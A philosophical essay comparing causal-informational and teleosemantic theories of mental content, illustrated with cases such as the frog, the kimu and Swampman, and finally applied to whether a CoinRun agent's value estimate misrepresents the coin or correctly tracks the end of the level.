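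This is the same problem as with the small fox mistaken for a cat. If H is about whatever reliably causes it, then H is about horses or cows on dark nights, so it was correct in the field. The same reasoning applies to anything else that might cause H, so H can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or".

Cummins points out in *Covariance II* that any cause becomes reliable if one describes the circumstances in enough detail. The same cow, at the same distance and in the same light, would presumably cause H again. This counts against the reply that cows are not reliable causes of H.

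Measuring the correlation makes the problem worse. If H occurs 97 times with a horse and 3 times with a cow in the dark, the probability of a horse given H is 0.97, but the probability of a horse or a cow in the dark is 1. By Dretske's definition, H carries information only about the disjunction. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, describes this as a "principle of charity" built into causal theories. On these theories, a state is about whatever it correlates with best, and a disjunction that includes the mistakes always correlates better.

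A state can have causes that it isn't about, even when no one has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a question about what kind of animal Fido is, which brings dogs to mind. A drug or an electrode might trigger the same brain activity. And whenever a real dog causes the state, the dog's image on the retina is also a cause. A satisfactory theory has to exclude all of these from the state's content, but it would be circular to exclude them on the grounds that the state isn't about them.

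### Fixing content while the agent learns

Dretske's 1981 solution divides a state's history into two periods. While the person is learning, a teacher makes sure the horses are close and clearly visible, so that only horses cause H. The information H carries in this period becomes its content. If a cow later causes H, H is false because its content is already fixed.

Fodor objects that people keep adjusting how they apply a concept, so learning has no definite end after which their misapplications begin to count as errors. The theory also covers only learned states, so an innate state could never be false. Cummins adds that animals apparently learn to recognize things without ever becoming perfect at it, so the kind of learning period Dretske needs may never occur.

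Fodor's main objection is that if a cow had wandered past on a dark night during the lessons, it would have caused H, just as it does afterwards. The lawful correlation that the lessons set up was therefore with horses or cows in the dark all along, and the teacher merely kept the cows away. Dretske can't easily dismiss cases that never arose, because he takes such cases into account elsewhere. He imagines a planet that has both water and a different liquid that passes for it, and holds that a person there who has only ever come across one of the two has a concept that covers both.

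Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the pupil if a cow had caused H. Fodor thinks this reply gives up the theory, because H's content would then depend on what the teacher intended rather than on a correlation. This objection is weaker for agents trained by reward, since a reward function applies corrections without intending anything. But the reply is then too permissive. CoinRun's reward function would have withheld reward from any agent that ran to the end and missed the coin, so the reply would count every state that guided the agent there as being about the coin, just as an appeal to the designers' intentions would. Dretske's later theory, from 1988, gives learning a different role and belongs with the teleosemantic theories.

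### Fixing content under good conditions

Dennis Stampe, who helped start the modern discussion of causal theories in the 1970s, compared mental states to the rings in a tree stump. If the weather has been normal, a tree with twelve rings is twelve years old. In a year of drought the tree may not grow a ring, and then the rings misrepresent its age. Similarly, one could say a state is about whatever causes it under normal or ideal conditions. In good light, at close range and with a clear view, only horses cause H. The cow caused H in the dark, so the cow is not part of H's content, and the person has made a mistake.

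It is hard to say which conditions are normal without already knowing what H is about. Choosing good light because it helps people recognize horses assumes that H is about horses. Fodor gives the example of a coin in someone's pocket. Its diameter varies slightly with the temperature of the air and of the person's body. Nothing about the coin makes one of these the thing it measures and the other a background condition. It is clear which temperature a thermometer measures, but only because the thermometer has a purpose.

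Even if one could specify the normal conditions, this would only show what H is about when those conditions hold. H might be about horses by day and about horses or cows by night. Fodor makes the same point about tree rings made by wood-boring insects. In normal conditions the rings would have shown the tree's age, but it doesn't follow that these rings are about its age and not the insects. Normal conditions also don't rule out that H is about an intermediate cause, since even in perfect light a horse causes H through an image on the retina.

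*Situated Neural Representations* defends a recent view related to this one, on which a neuron's content is whatever it responds to most under relatively good sensory conditions. It makes no difference whether we call that content "fly", "food" or "small dark moving entity", as long as the labels apply to the same things where the animal lives. This seems reasonable for an animal that stays in its habitat. In CoinRun's training levels, "coin" and "end of the level" were likewise interchangeable, but the choice between them mattered once the experimenters moved the coin.

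Fodor concluded in 1984 that the distinction between normal and abnormal conditions is secure only where something has a purpose, and that for mental states this would have to be a natural purpose that nobody intended. By 1987 he was trying to avoid relying on purposes.

### Making the mistakes depend on the successes

Fodor's new proposal starts from the observation that people can mistake cows for horses only because they can recognize horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this theory, called asymmetric dependence, as three conditions. Applied to the example, H is about horses if

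1. it is a law that horses cause H;
2. anything else that causes H does so only because horses do, whereas horses don't cause H because the other things do;
3. this dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how H came about.

Pavlov's dogs show why the theory needs the third condition. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food once did, but the dog's salivation is not about food. The third condition excludes this case because the bell's effect depended on the food's effect only in the past.

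The theory seems to give the right result for the cow. If horses stopped causing H, a cow that looked like a horse would stop causing it too. If the person learned to recognize cows in the dark, cows would stop causing H but horses would not. The cow's link to H depends on the horse's link and not the other way round, so H is about horses and was wrong when the cow caused it on the dark night. The theory also excludes questions about horses from what H is about, since they cause H only because H already has a link to horses.

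Cummins doubts that the dependence runs in only one direction. His example is a person who mistakes shrews for mice, but the argument applies equally well to horses and cows. Horses cause H by looking horsey, and so do cows in the dark. A link can break either between the animal and the horsey look or between that look and H.

| What changes | Do horses still cause H? | Do cows in the dark still cause H? |
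|---|---|---|
| Horsey looks no longer cause H | No | No |
| Horses no longer look horsey | No | Yes |
| Cows in the dark no longer look horsey | Yes | No |

The first row treats both animals alike, and the second and third mirror each other. To get the asymmetry, Fodor has to break the horse's link as in the first row and the cow's link as in the third. Cummins admits this may be technically defensible, but doubts that such a carefully chosen pair of possibilities explains why H is about horses.

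The table also suggests another candidate for H's content, namely horsey looks. If horsey looks no longer caused H, horses would no longer cause it either. But if horses came to look different, horsey looks would still cause H. The link from horses to H therefore depends on the link from horsey looks to H, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions H seems to be about horsey looks. In practice, horses can cause H through many sights and sounds, each of which would still cause H if the others stopped doing so. There may then be no basic causal link that the rest depend on, in which case H would have no content.

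Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that an electrode could produce the brain activity directly, whether or not horses could, which breaks the second condition for nearly any state. They also raised the case of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart. Anything that stopped one of them from causing a person's "jade" state would have stopped the other, so neither link is more basic. Finally, the obvious explanation of why the dependence holds is circular, because it relies on the content of H, which the dependence was meant to explain. On that explanation, cows cause H because H means "horse" and the person mistakes the cow for a horse.

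### Choosing the strongest dependence

The most recent of these repairs keeps the statistics and changes the comparison. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposes that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, whatever caused it on a given occasion. Artiga and Sebastián state the theory as two conditions. A state R is about S if

P(R | S) > P(R | any other thing), and

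P(S | R) > P(S | any other state)

The first condition requires that S trigger R more reliably than anything else does. The second requires that R be a better sign of S than any other state in the same mind. For example, a general "mammal" state may respond to horses, but H is a better sign of a horse.

Suppose a person meets 100 horses and 100 cows. H occurs with 90 of the horses and with 2 of the cows, the only 2 the person meets in the dark.

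| Candidate for what H is about | Cases | Cases with H | P(H given the candidate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Cow | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Horse or cow | 200 | 92 | 0.46 |
| Horse or cow in the dark | 102 | 92 | 0.902 |

The horse scores higher than the cow, and also higher than the plain disjunction, because most cows don't trigger H. This is progress, since H can now be about horses and still occur when there is only a cow. But the disjunction in the last row scores slightly higher than the horse. A theory of this kind needs a reason to exclude candidates that include the circumstances of the mistake.

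In *Neurosemantics and Categories*, Eliasmith (2005) proposes that a state refers to the set of causes on which it has the highest statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions", measured by mutual information. He excludes candidates such as "cow in the dark" because they already specify a condition, so one can't measure the state's dependence on them under all conditions. He then uses two comparisons to explain how a person can mistake a cow for a horse at night. Under all conditions taken together, the person's state H depends most on horses, which determines the properties it ascribes. Under the conditions of that night, H depends most on the cow, so the person ascribes those properties to the cow.

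Because the theory requires considering all conditions, it also takes in levels outside the training data. In CoinRun's original levels, the imagined state carries 0.71 bits about both the coin and the end of the level. Once levels with displaced coins count as well, the state depends more on the end. On the theory, the state is then about the end alone, even if the margin is as small as 0.71 bits to 0.68. Eliasmith allows that dependence comes in degrees, but he uses its strength to measure how precise a representation is, so the state is not partly about the coin.

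Artiga and Sebastián object that a state can be wrong more often than it is right. Droneflies are harmless insects that evolved to look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. Suppose that each insect triggers the predator's "bee" state with probability 0.6, and that 60% of the insects are droneflies. Out of 100 insects, 36 droneflies and 24 bees will trigger the state. Bees don't satisfy Usher's first condition, because the two probabilities are equal, and if bees evolved to look slightly less typical, droneflies would satisfy it. The state would then be about a harmless insect, and it would be hard to explain why a hungry predator leaves that insect alone. Similarly, if a person met horses mostly in fog and cows mostly in the dark, cows might trigger H more dependably, and under the theory, H would then be mistaken when a horse triggered it.

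Artiga and Sebastián also argue that one could change the content of an animal's state by killing some bees. This seems a fair objection to mutual information, which depends on how common things are. It is a weaker objection to Usher's first condition, because the probability that a bee triggers the state is the same however many bees there are.

Usher's second condition also causes a problem because it allows only one state to be about any given thing. A person can follow a moving object by sight and hearing, and the brain network for one sense will nearly always be a slightly better sign of the object's path than the network for the other. The theory implies that only the better one represents the path. The same problem would arise for an agent with several states that track the same reward.

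A state also tends to depend most strongly on the wrong link in the causal chain. Cells in one area of the human brain respond to faces, but their activity depends more closely on the activity of the cells that feed into them, and on anything that looks like a face. Eliasmith rules out causes inside the system by requiring that what a state is about fall outside the computational description of the brain. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this still leaves light and appearances as candidates, and that it wrongly excludes brain states that are about other brain states. A learning agent's value estimate would usually correlate most closely with the pixels and internal activity that produce it, and less closely with coins, walls or reward.

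Informational theories still have defenders. In a later paper, *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argues that statistical relations explain misrepresentation better than biological functions do, and better match how neuroscientists work. Artiga and Sebastián agree that neuroscientists often identify what a cell represents by finding the stimulus that excites it most. But they think only something like a function could make a state represent a face when the state correlates better with signals from the eye. They note that it would then be unclear what the correlation contributes.

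## Teleosemantic theories: a state is about what it was selected to deal with

A pineal gland too damaged to release melatonin still has the function of releasing it. Teleosemantic theories use this gap between having a function and performing it to explain how a mental state can be wrong. Suppose a state has the function of occurring when a horse is present. If a cow causes it on a dark night, the state has failed to perform its function, even if cows in the dark reliably cause it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan published the first full version of the idea in 1984, and the name comes from *telos*, the Greek for "end" or "goal".

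### Functions as selected effects

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. Most teleosemantic theories explain the difference by history. Pumping blood helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce, so natural selection preserved hearts, whereas the noise made no difference. On this view, a thing's function is its selected effect, meaning the effect of earlier things of its type that explains why the type still exists.

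Since this definition refers to the past, a heart can have the function of pumping even if it can't pump. A rare effect can also be a function. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, but fertilization is still their function.

Evolution can't have given anyone a state for recognizing carburettors, so many of these theories also allow functions to come from learning. What counts as selection is disputed. The philosopher Justin Garson argues that selection doesn't require copying, and that it's enough for some items to persist while others disappear, as happens with connections in the brain. Training a neural network would count as selection only under a broad definition of this kind, because training adjusts the connections of a single network rather than breeding new networks from successful ones.

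Millikan has another way to deal with novelty. The mechanisms that colour an octopus's skin have the function of hiding the octopus. A particular pattern inherits from them the function of hiding this octopus on this patch of seabed, even if no octopus has produced that pattern before. Garson and other critics object that the traditional theory can't give functions to traits that first appear during an individual's life. Roloff replies in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that the objection misunderstands these inherited functions.

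### What learning recruited a state to indicate

Dretske's later theory keeps his strict notion of indication and adds functions. A state can't indicate something absent, but it can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating, and Dretske counted such a failure as misrepresentation.

He applied the idea to ocean bacteria that live in sediment without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their home waters also leads down to the sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up and die. The magnets have made a mistake if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria's history seems to support both descriptions, since the magnets indicated the sediment by indicating the field.

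In 1986 Dretske argued that a creature's state can be about a distant thing only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it. If it can, no fixed list of nearer signs, such as "magnetic north or dim light", covers everything the state has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this requirement seems to rule out misrepresentation by innate senses. By 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped the requirement for content in general, but he still held that a state can acquire the kind of content that can explain behaviour only through learning.

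On the 1988 view, the bird learned to peck at red pellets because its state indicated them, and this gave the state the function of indicating pellets. If the bird later pecks at a red bead, the state has misrepresented the bead as a pellet.

The strict definition of indication still causes a problem. If even one red bead had lain among the pellets during the bird's training, the state would not have made the presence of a pellet certain. It would then never have indicated pellets, so learning could not have recruited it because it indicated them. Dretske could avoid this only by counting the absence of beads as a background condition.

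### What the consumer needs

Millikan's theory does not require certainty. It starts from a producer that makes a representation and a consumer that uses it, which evolution or learning has fitted to work together. They may be two animals or two parts of one brain. Papineau, who holds a similar theory, gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run up trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because those are the dangers the responses suit.

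In Papineau's general scheme, a state R leads the consumer to some behaviour B, and the consumer has the function of achieving an end E. R then represents C, the condition that ensures B brings about E. For the eagle call, B is looking up, E is survival, and C is the presence of an eagle.

Suppose clouds and aeroplanes set off 95 of every 100 eagle calls. On Papineau's theory, the call is still about eagles, whereas it would be about clouds or aeroplanes if content depended on the most common cause. A needless glance does little harm and missing an eagle can be fatal, so the benefits of the five genuine alarms can outweigh the harm of the other 95.

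Philosophers have tested these theories above all on the frog, which darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving objects. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and a prey-catching system consumes it. Millikan's argument about the signal has four steps:

1. The prey-catching system exists today because it supplied ancestral frogs with food.
2. It did so on occasions when there was food at the place where the signal directed the tongue.
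3. A signal is about the condition that explains how its consumer succeeded on the occasions that led selection to preserve it.
4. The frog's signal is therefore about food, and means roughly "frog food here, now".

The third step concerns how the consumer normally succeeded, so it excludes success by luck. In one of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets water, but its belief about the stream was false and did not fit its behaviour to the facts, as beliefs are supposed to do.

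Millikan's argument also offers an answer to the problem of the bacteria. The frog's signal is not about the light reflecting off a fly or the image on the frog's retina, because neither feeds the frog. By the same reasoning, the bacteria's magnets are about the oxygen-free sediment rather than the magnetic field, which alone does not keep bacteria alive.

The theory covers signals that no animal has used before, because selection can favour a general rule for matching signals to conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* give the rule for the dance a honeybee performs in the hive after finding nectar. If the bee's run points x degrees clockwise from the vertical and is y centimetres long, the nectar lies x degrees clockwise from the direction of the sun, at a distance of k × y, where k is a constant that biologists have to measure.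 If k were 100 metres per centimetre, a run of 2.35 centimetres would mean nectar at 235 metres, even if no bee had ever made a run of that length before.

One objection is that success always depends on more than food. The frog also needed oxygen and gravity, but nobody thinks its signal is about them. Several of Millikan's interpreters reply that only conditions specific to the signal count, and oxygen is present whether or not the signal occurs.

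This reply doesn't help with rarer dangers. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy one if a crow is standing beside it. Karen Neander, who developed a rival theory, argued that Millikan's signal would have to mean "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby", and so on. Millikan answers that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a signal only if it were sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, and it is not. This answer is reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on what the producer can detect, and it is unclear whether Millikan's original theory allowed for that.

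Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a harder case. The kimu are imaginary creatures, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, B is about the absence of snorf, not red. But a kimu with B may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly approach a red flag planted in a crowd of them.

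Millikan accepts the result. She argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent its food as nourishing, because it cannot see that the food is nourishing. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Avoiding snorf does benefit the kimu, but the flag example suggests that this benefit is a poor guide to what they will pursue. Like the mouse that ran to the corner of the maze, they pursue something that used to accompany what was good for them.

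Papineau extends the theory to desires, which have directive content. A desire is about the effect that selection or learning favoured it for producing. Because that effect leads to others, he takes the desire to be about the most immediate effect that is its own function to produce. A desire for water has fulfilled its function when water enters the body, even if a diseased stomach then makes the water useless. Beliefs are about the conditions under which actions satisfy desires. If a belief sends a hungry person to the fridge, it is the belief that the fridge contains food.

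Teleosemantic theories have trouble with novel desires, because no selection process has favoured, for example, a desire to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that such a desire combines concepts that got their content from simpler desires and beliefs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia says this reply still needs working out in detail.

### What the producer responds to

Neander looks instead at the system that makes the representation. Her theory covers only the states of the senses, and holds that such a state is about what the system has the function of responding to. For a visual system to respond to red, red things must cause it to change its state. Neander's argument about the frog also has four steps:

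1. A visual system has the function of responding to a property only if selection favoured ancestral systems for responding to it.
2. Ancestral frogs' visual systems responded to things because they were small, dark and moving. How nutritious the things were had no effect on the signal.
3. Selection can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had.
4. The signal is therefore about something small, dark and moving, and not about food.

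Neander agrees that food explains why the sensitivity was worth having, but she treats this as a background fact about evolution rather than part of the content. She treats infections and crows the same way, so her theory avoids the endless list of exceptions. It also implies that the kimu's state is about red.

The frog's visual system responds to light from the fly as well as to the fly, so Neander adds a rule to exclude the light from what the state is about. Selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to small, dark, moving things, and not the other way round. Some critics doubt that this rule fits the rest of her theory.

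A more common complaint is that Neander's theory allows for too little error. If a frog snaps at a dark pellet drifting past, its signal is correct on her theory, though the frog gets nothing to eat. She can reply that error is still possible, because frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay area in the brain, signal wrongly when they try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. She also argues that the contents she assigns fit the view in vision science that the brain represents visible features first and deeper properties only later.

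Neander's second and third steps are hard to dispute. Millikan can accept both and still reject the conclusion, because she does not think a state has to be about something that causes it. Thoughts about tomorrow, for example, are not caused by tomorrow. Neander avoids this example by restricting her theory to the senses, but that leaves open how other mental states get their content. Todd Ganson has also found a difficulty within the senses. People judge distance partly from visual cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it, so it is unclear how Neander's theory could make the resulting states about distance.

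### What stabilized the behaviour

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) combines functions with the correlations that informational theories rely on. The functions belong to outcomes of behaviour, such as reaching food. An outcome must be robust, which means the system must produce it in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely passes.

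Some process must also have stabilized the outcome, meaning that it made the system likely to keep producing that outcome. This process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or an organism's behaviour helping that organism to persist. The review *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea* gives the example of earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil better for them. Designers can also give a system such a function, but the function then depends on what is already in the designers' minds.

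An internal state is then about whichever of its correlations directly explains how the system achieved the outcome. Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies*, works through the case of a rat that sees food from a place L in a maze, computes a route and gets there. Eating the food reinforces the whole process. While the rat was at L, a certain cell in its brain was firing, and the firing correlated with three things:

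- the rat was at L;
- there was a black dot on the floor;
- the landmarks stood at certain angles to one another.

Only the fact that the rat was at L directly explains why setting off in that direction led to food. The dot helps explain this only if we add that a rat near the dot is probably at L. The cell is therefore about the place, even if the rat recognizes the place by the landmarks.

Other states get their content from the part they play in a computation. In another of Shea's cases, some states correlate with colour and others with local motion, and the brain combines them into a state that correlates with the direction a whole object is moving. Only the object's direction explains why reaching for it succeeded. The earlier states are about colour and local motion because these correlations explain how the final state matches the object's direction. Shea also allows states to have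 content because they are arranged like a map, with relations to one another that mirror relations in the world, provided that later processing uses those relations.

Shea does not need to divide a system neatly into a producer and a consumer, which is hard to do in a brain because nearly every neuron both receives and sends signals. Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, thinks that Millikan's kind of theory can still make this division, because neuroscientists already investigate which area sends signals to which. For example, two areas of the human brain respond to faces, and the standard view was that the first detects a face and the second identifies it. But some patients with damage to the first area can still tell that they are looking at a face, which suggests that signals may run from the second area to the first.

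### Fly, food, or small dark moving thing

On Shea's theory, the frog's signal is about a fly. There was a fly where the tongue landed, and eating it helped to stabilize the behaviour. The fly's colour did not help the frog survive. Shea admits that it may be unclear whether the relevant cause was a fly or a "flying nutritious object". He adds that in a real frog, several processes probably use such an early signal, which would favour the content "little black thing". Dretske's 1988 theory is less applicable here because the frog's response is presumably innate.

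The candidates differ in when they make the signal correct:

| What the frog snaps at | If the signal is about food (Millikan) | If it is about flies (Shea) | If it is about small, dark, moving things (Neander) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nourishing fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Fly with no food value | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Drifting dark pellet | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Experimenter's hand | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

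Fodor argued that we cannot use functions to choose between such candidates. Suppose all the flies in the frog's pond, and nothing else there, were small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can describe the function either way. If content depends on which description we choose, it isn't a natural fact about the frog.

Neander asks which property the frog's visual system was sensitive to, and Millikan asks which property made the prey-catching system succeed. Each question has a definite answer even if the properties always occur together. But the answers differ, and the frog's history does not show which question to ask.

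Neander illustrated the underlying difficulty with an example about antelopes. A change in their haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground with richer pasture, and this improved their health and their chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects, so all of them seem to belong to its function. Likewise, selection favoured the frog's detector both because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because this got the frog fed.

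Some philosophers combine the candidates. Nicholas Agar proposes that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez thinks it is about the natural kind whose members tend to have all these properties, so its content is close to "fly". Others accept that there is no single answer. Bergman compares the indeterminacy to vagueness, and argues that it would not be catastrophic for teleosemantics and need not spread to human beliefs and desires.

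Which account of content is most useful depends on what one wants to explain. Neander's is better for predicting what a frog will snap at in a laboratory, while Millikan's or Shea's better explains why snapping has kept frogs alive. These explanations compete only over whether the frog has made a mistake about the pellet, and on that question Bergman's view seems reasonable.

### A duplicate without a history

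In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984. If content depends on selected effects, Swampman has no thoughts, because nothing in him has a history of selection. Many people find this very hard to believe.

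Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, defends the conclusion by asking what would put Swampman in the same category as other thinkers. A student can learn about frogs in general by examining one frog, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection removes most harmful changes. Humans form a kind for the same reason. Swampman also resembles Davidson for a reason, since they have the same internal structure, but that reason connects him only to Davidson. We can infer from the fact that humans salivate that Swampman does too, but only by first inferring that Davidson probably does. No causal process links humans in general to Swampman, so he falls outside the science of human psychology.

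Millikan argues that no use of his brain is correct or incorrect. If cannibals could make good soup from it, making soup would be as much its function as thinking. She concludes that his internal states are neither true nor false, and that he therefore does not think.

The argument about kinds is a good reason not to classify Swampman as human, but a less convincing reason to deny that he thinks. If consciousness depends only on a person's present physical state, Swampman has the same sensation of red as Davidson did. Presumably it then seems to him that something is red, which already looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that consciousness depends only on the present state. Neander and Papineau argued instead that a being could be conscious without having states about anything.

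Papineau also thinks the example is irrelevant. On his view, teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, just as chemistry describes what water is, so a merely possible Swampman is no evidence against it. Peter Schulte objects that if Swampman could have had thoughts, content can't simply be a matter of selection. Other philosophers drop the requirement of a selection history. According to Bence Nanay, a trait's function is roughly whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it, so Swampman's states can have functions from the start. This account of function has drawn heavy criticism.

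On Shea's theory, Swampman would lack content only until selection, learning or his own persistence had stabilized some of his behaviour, which makes the result easier to accept. Networks trained in the usual way don't face the problem. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* notes that a training algorithm optimized the language model, humans optimized the algorithm, and evolution optimized the humans. But if someone gave a network random weights that happened to match a trained network's, the trained network would have content and its double would not, according to the historical theories, even though no examination of the two could reveal the difference.

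### Whether consumers need information

People often explain success by truth. For example, a hungry person found food because their belief that there was some in the fridge was true. Shea's *Consumers Need Information* (2007) argues that teleosemantics can't account for such explanations in simple organisms. On a consumer theory, a state's content is the condition under which the behaviour it prompts succeeds. Saying that the behaviour succeeded because the state was true then just means that it succeeded because the condition for its success held. This is as uninformative as saying that a pill sends people to sleep because it has the power to do so.

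Shea proposed an additional condition on the input side. A state R is about C only if R also carries information about C, and if this fact helps to explain why the system evolved. R carries the information if, for some common natural reason within a certain region,

chance(C given R) > chance(C without R)

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* that such a weak correlation can't do what Shea wants. Male fireflies of one species approach the flashes of their females, but females of a predatory species imitate the flashes and eat the males that come. So a male's response to a flash carries information about both a mate and a predator. A false state also carries the same information as a true one of the same type, so the information does not explain why the true one succeeds.

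The condition may also exclude too much. Suppose a bee performs the dance for nectar at 235 metres, which no bee has performed before, and there is no nectar there. The dance has never correlated with anything, so on Shea's proposal it has no content, although it seems to be false. Shea could require only that the whole set of dances correlate with nectar locations, but Artiga discusses the version that applies to each type of signal.

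Artiga also denies that the original explanation was circular. Teleosemantics defines content by past successes and uses it to explain present ones. Tusks are an adaptation because they helped elephants in the past, even if they no longer help now that hunters kill elephants for ivory. Similarly, a state can have its content whether or not the behaviour it prompts succeeds this time. Millikan also replied to Shea in 2007, arguing that natural information helps to explain how simple representational systems get their input, but that one can explain success by truth without mentioning it.

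Artiga's point about past and present seems to answer the charge of circularity. But it doesn't explain why the frog's signal so often occurs when there is food. To explain that, we have to mention the correlation between food and small, dark, moving things. So a full explanation of the frog's success has to include information, even if information is not part of what gives the signal its content.

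### Whether content explains anything

The philosopher Frances Egan has raised two objections to Shea's 2018 theory. A state stands in many objective relations to the world, and she thinks picking out one of them as its content reflects the explainer's interests. She also argues that correlations between internal states and distant things are enough to explain behaviour, so calling one of them "content" adds nothing.

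Shea replies to the first objection that the choice depends on causes. The rat succeeded because it was at L, not because of the black dot, and this is true whatever anyone is interested in. He compares this to the length of a book, which depends on the number of words and not on how hard the book is to explain, though longer books tend to be harder. He replies to the second objection that correlations can explain how the rat reliably reaches food, but that explaining why reaching food counts as a success also requires the history that stabilized the behaviour.

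In *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, Rupert (2021) questions whether cognitive science needs to explain success. He thinks the field explains why people's behaviour differs from what chance would produce. If a screen flashes the word "stamp" too briefly for people to notice it, they are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name pieces of furniture. Psychologists explain this with representations, though writing "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure. The same is true of many delusions, and of throwing a broken can-opener across the room.

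Shea could reply that the states got their content from other tasks, in which people did succeed or fail. Rupert doubts this would work, because on Shea's own theory a state keeps its content only where the system processes it in the same way. Rupert's examples are a serious problem for a theory of all human thought, but they matter less for an agent trained by reward, because training strengthens some behaviour and weakens the rest, and an observer can identify what it strengthened without knowing what any of the agent's states are about.

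## Where the theories disagree about one trained agent

Suppose the CoinRun agent reaches the wall at the end of a test level and there is no coin beside it. Its critic still gives a high estimate of future reward, because the estimate depends on the wall and hardly at all on the coin. Theories of content disagree about whether this estimate is a mistake. The philosophers who proposed these theories did not discuss CoinRun, so the verdicts below apply them to a new case. The verdicts concern the estimate only as a description, leaving aside whether it also directs the agent to act.

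### Verdicts at an empty wall

On Usher's and Eliasmith's theories, a state is about whatever it depends on most strongly. If levels with displaced coins are counted, the critic's estimate is about the end of the level, and it is correct because the agent is there. Fodor's theory gives the same result, since a wall without a coin raises the estimate and a coin without a wall does not. The estimate may depend even more closely on some pattern of pixels, but it would still be correct because that pattern is also on the screen. Dretske's 1981 theory does not determine whether the estimate is about the coin or the end of the level, because it fixes content during learning, when the two always occurred together.

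Neander's theory is teleosemantic, but it also implies that the estimate is correct. Training could preserve only sensitivities that the network had, and the network responded to the wall. Coins explain why this response was useful, but Neander would not count them as part of what the estimate represents, just as she excludes the food value of flies from what the frog represents. Her theory covers only the senses, so applying it to a forecast of reward is questionable.

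For Millikan and Papineau, what a state means depends on what its consumer needs. In training, the consumer of the critic's estimates was the learning process, which used them to calculate prediction errors and adjust the actor. A high estimate served this purpose when there was reward ahead, and all the reward came from coins. A high estimate therefore means something like "reward ahead" or "coin nearby", and at the empty wall it is false. The agent isn't learning during a test, so nothing uses the estimates then, but on these theories a state can keep its function while nothing is using it.

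Shea's theory also implies an error. Reward stabilized the agent's habit of reaching the coin. Being near the coin directly explains why the agent's next moves succeeded, while being near the wall explains it only because coins stood beside walls.

| Theory | What the high estimate is about | At an empty wall | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usher, Eliasmith, Fodor | The end of the level | Correct | How the estimate changes when experimenters move the wall and the coin separately |
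| Neander | The wall's appearance | Correct | Which features the network responded to during training |
| Millikan, Papineau | Reward ahead, or the coin that supplies it | Wrong | How the learning process used the estimates |
| Shea | The coin | Wrong | Which outcome the reward strengthened, and what explains the agent's success in reaching it |

The critic correctly represents a proxy if a state's content is what the state now depends on, but it may be misrepresenting the coin if the content is what explained the state's reinforcement. Both descriptions fit the same network, estimate and run to the end of the level, so watching the agent for longer won't show which theory is right. Nor will the evidence in the table, which can only show what each theory implies about the agent.

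### What depends on the choice

Once an agent has stopped learning, we can predict its critic's estimate better from what the estimate depends on now than from its training history. Someone who knows that the estimate follows the wall can predict it in any level, wherever the coin is, and knowing that coins explained its reinforcement adds nothing. If training resumes, the history becomes more useful because the same reward function will go on correcting the critic. In either case, we can't tell from the content of the estimate what the agent will do next, since the actor had its own proxy and ran straight through the wall.

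An engineer can call the estimate inaccurate without any theory of content. If the agent will never turn back for the coin, the value at the empty wall is 0, and an estimate of 9 is too high by 9. We can use a theory of content to judge whether the state also misrepresents something, or only fails as the forecast of reward that the engineer wanted.

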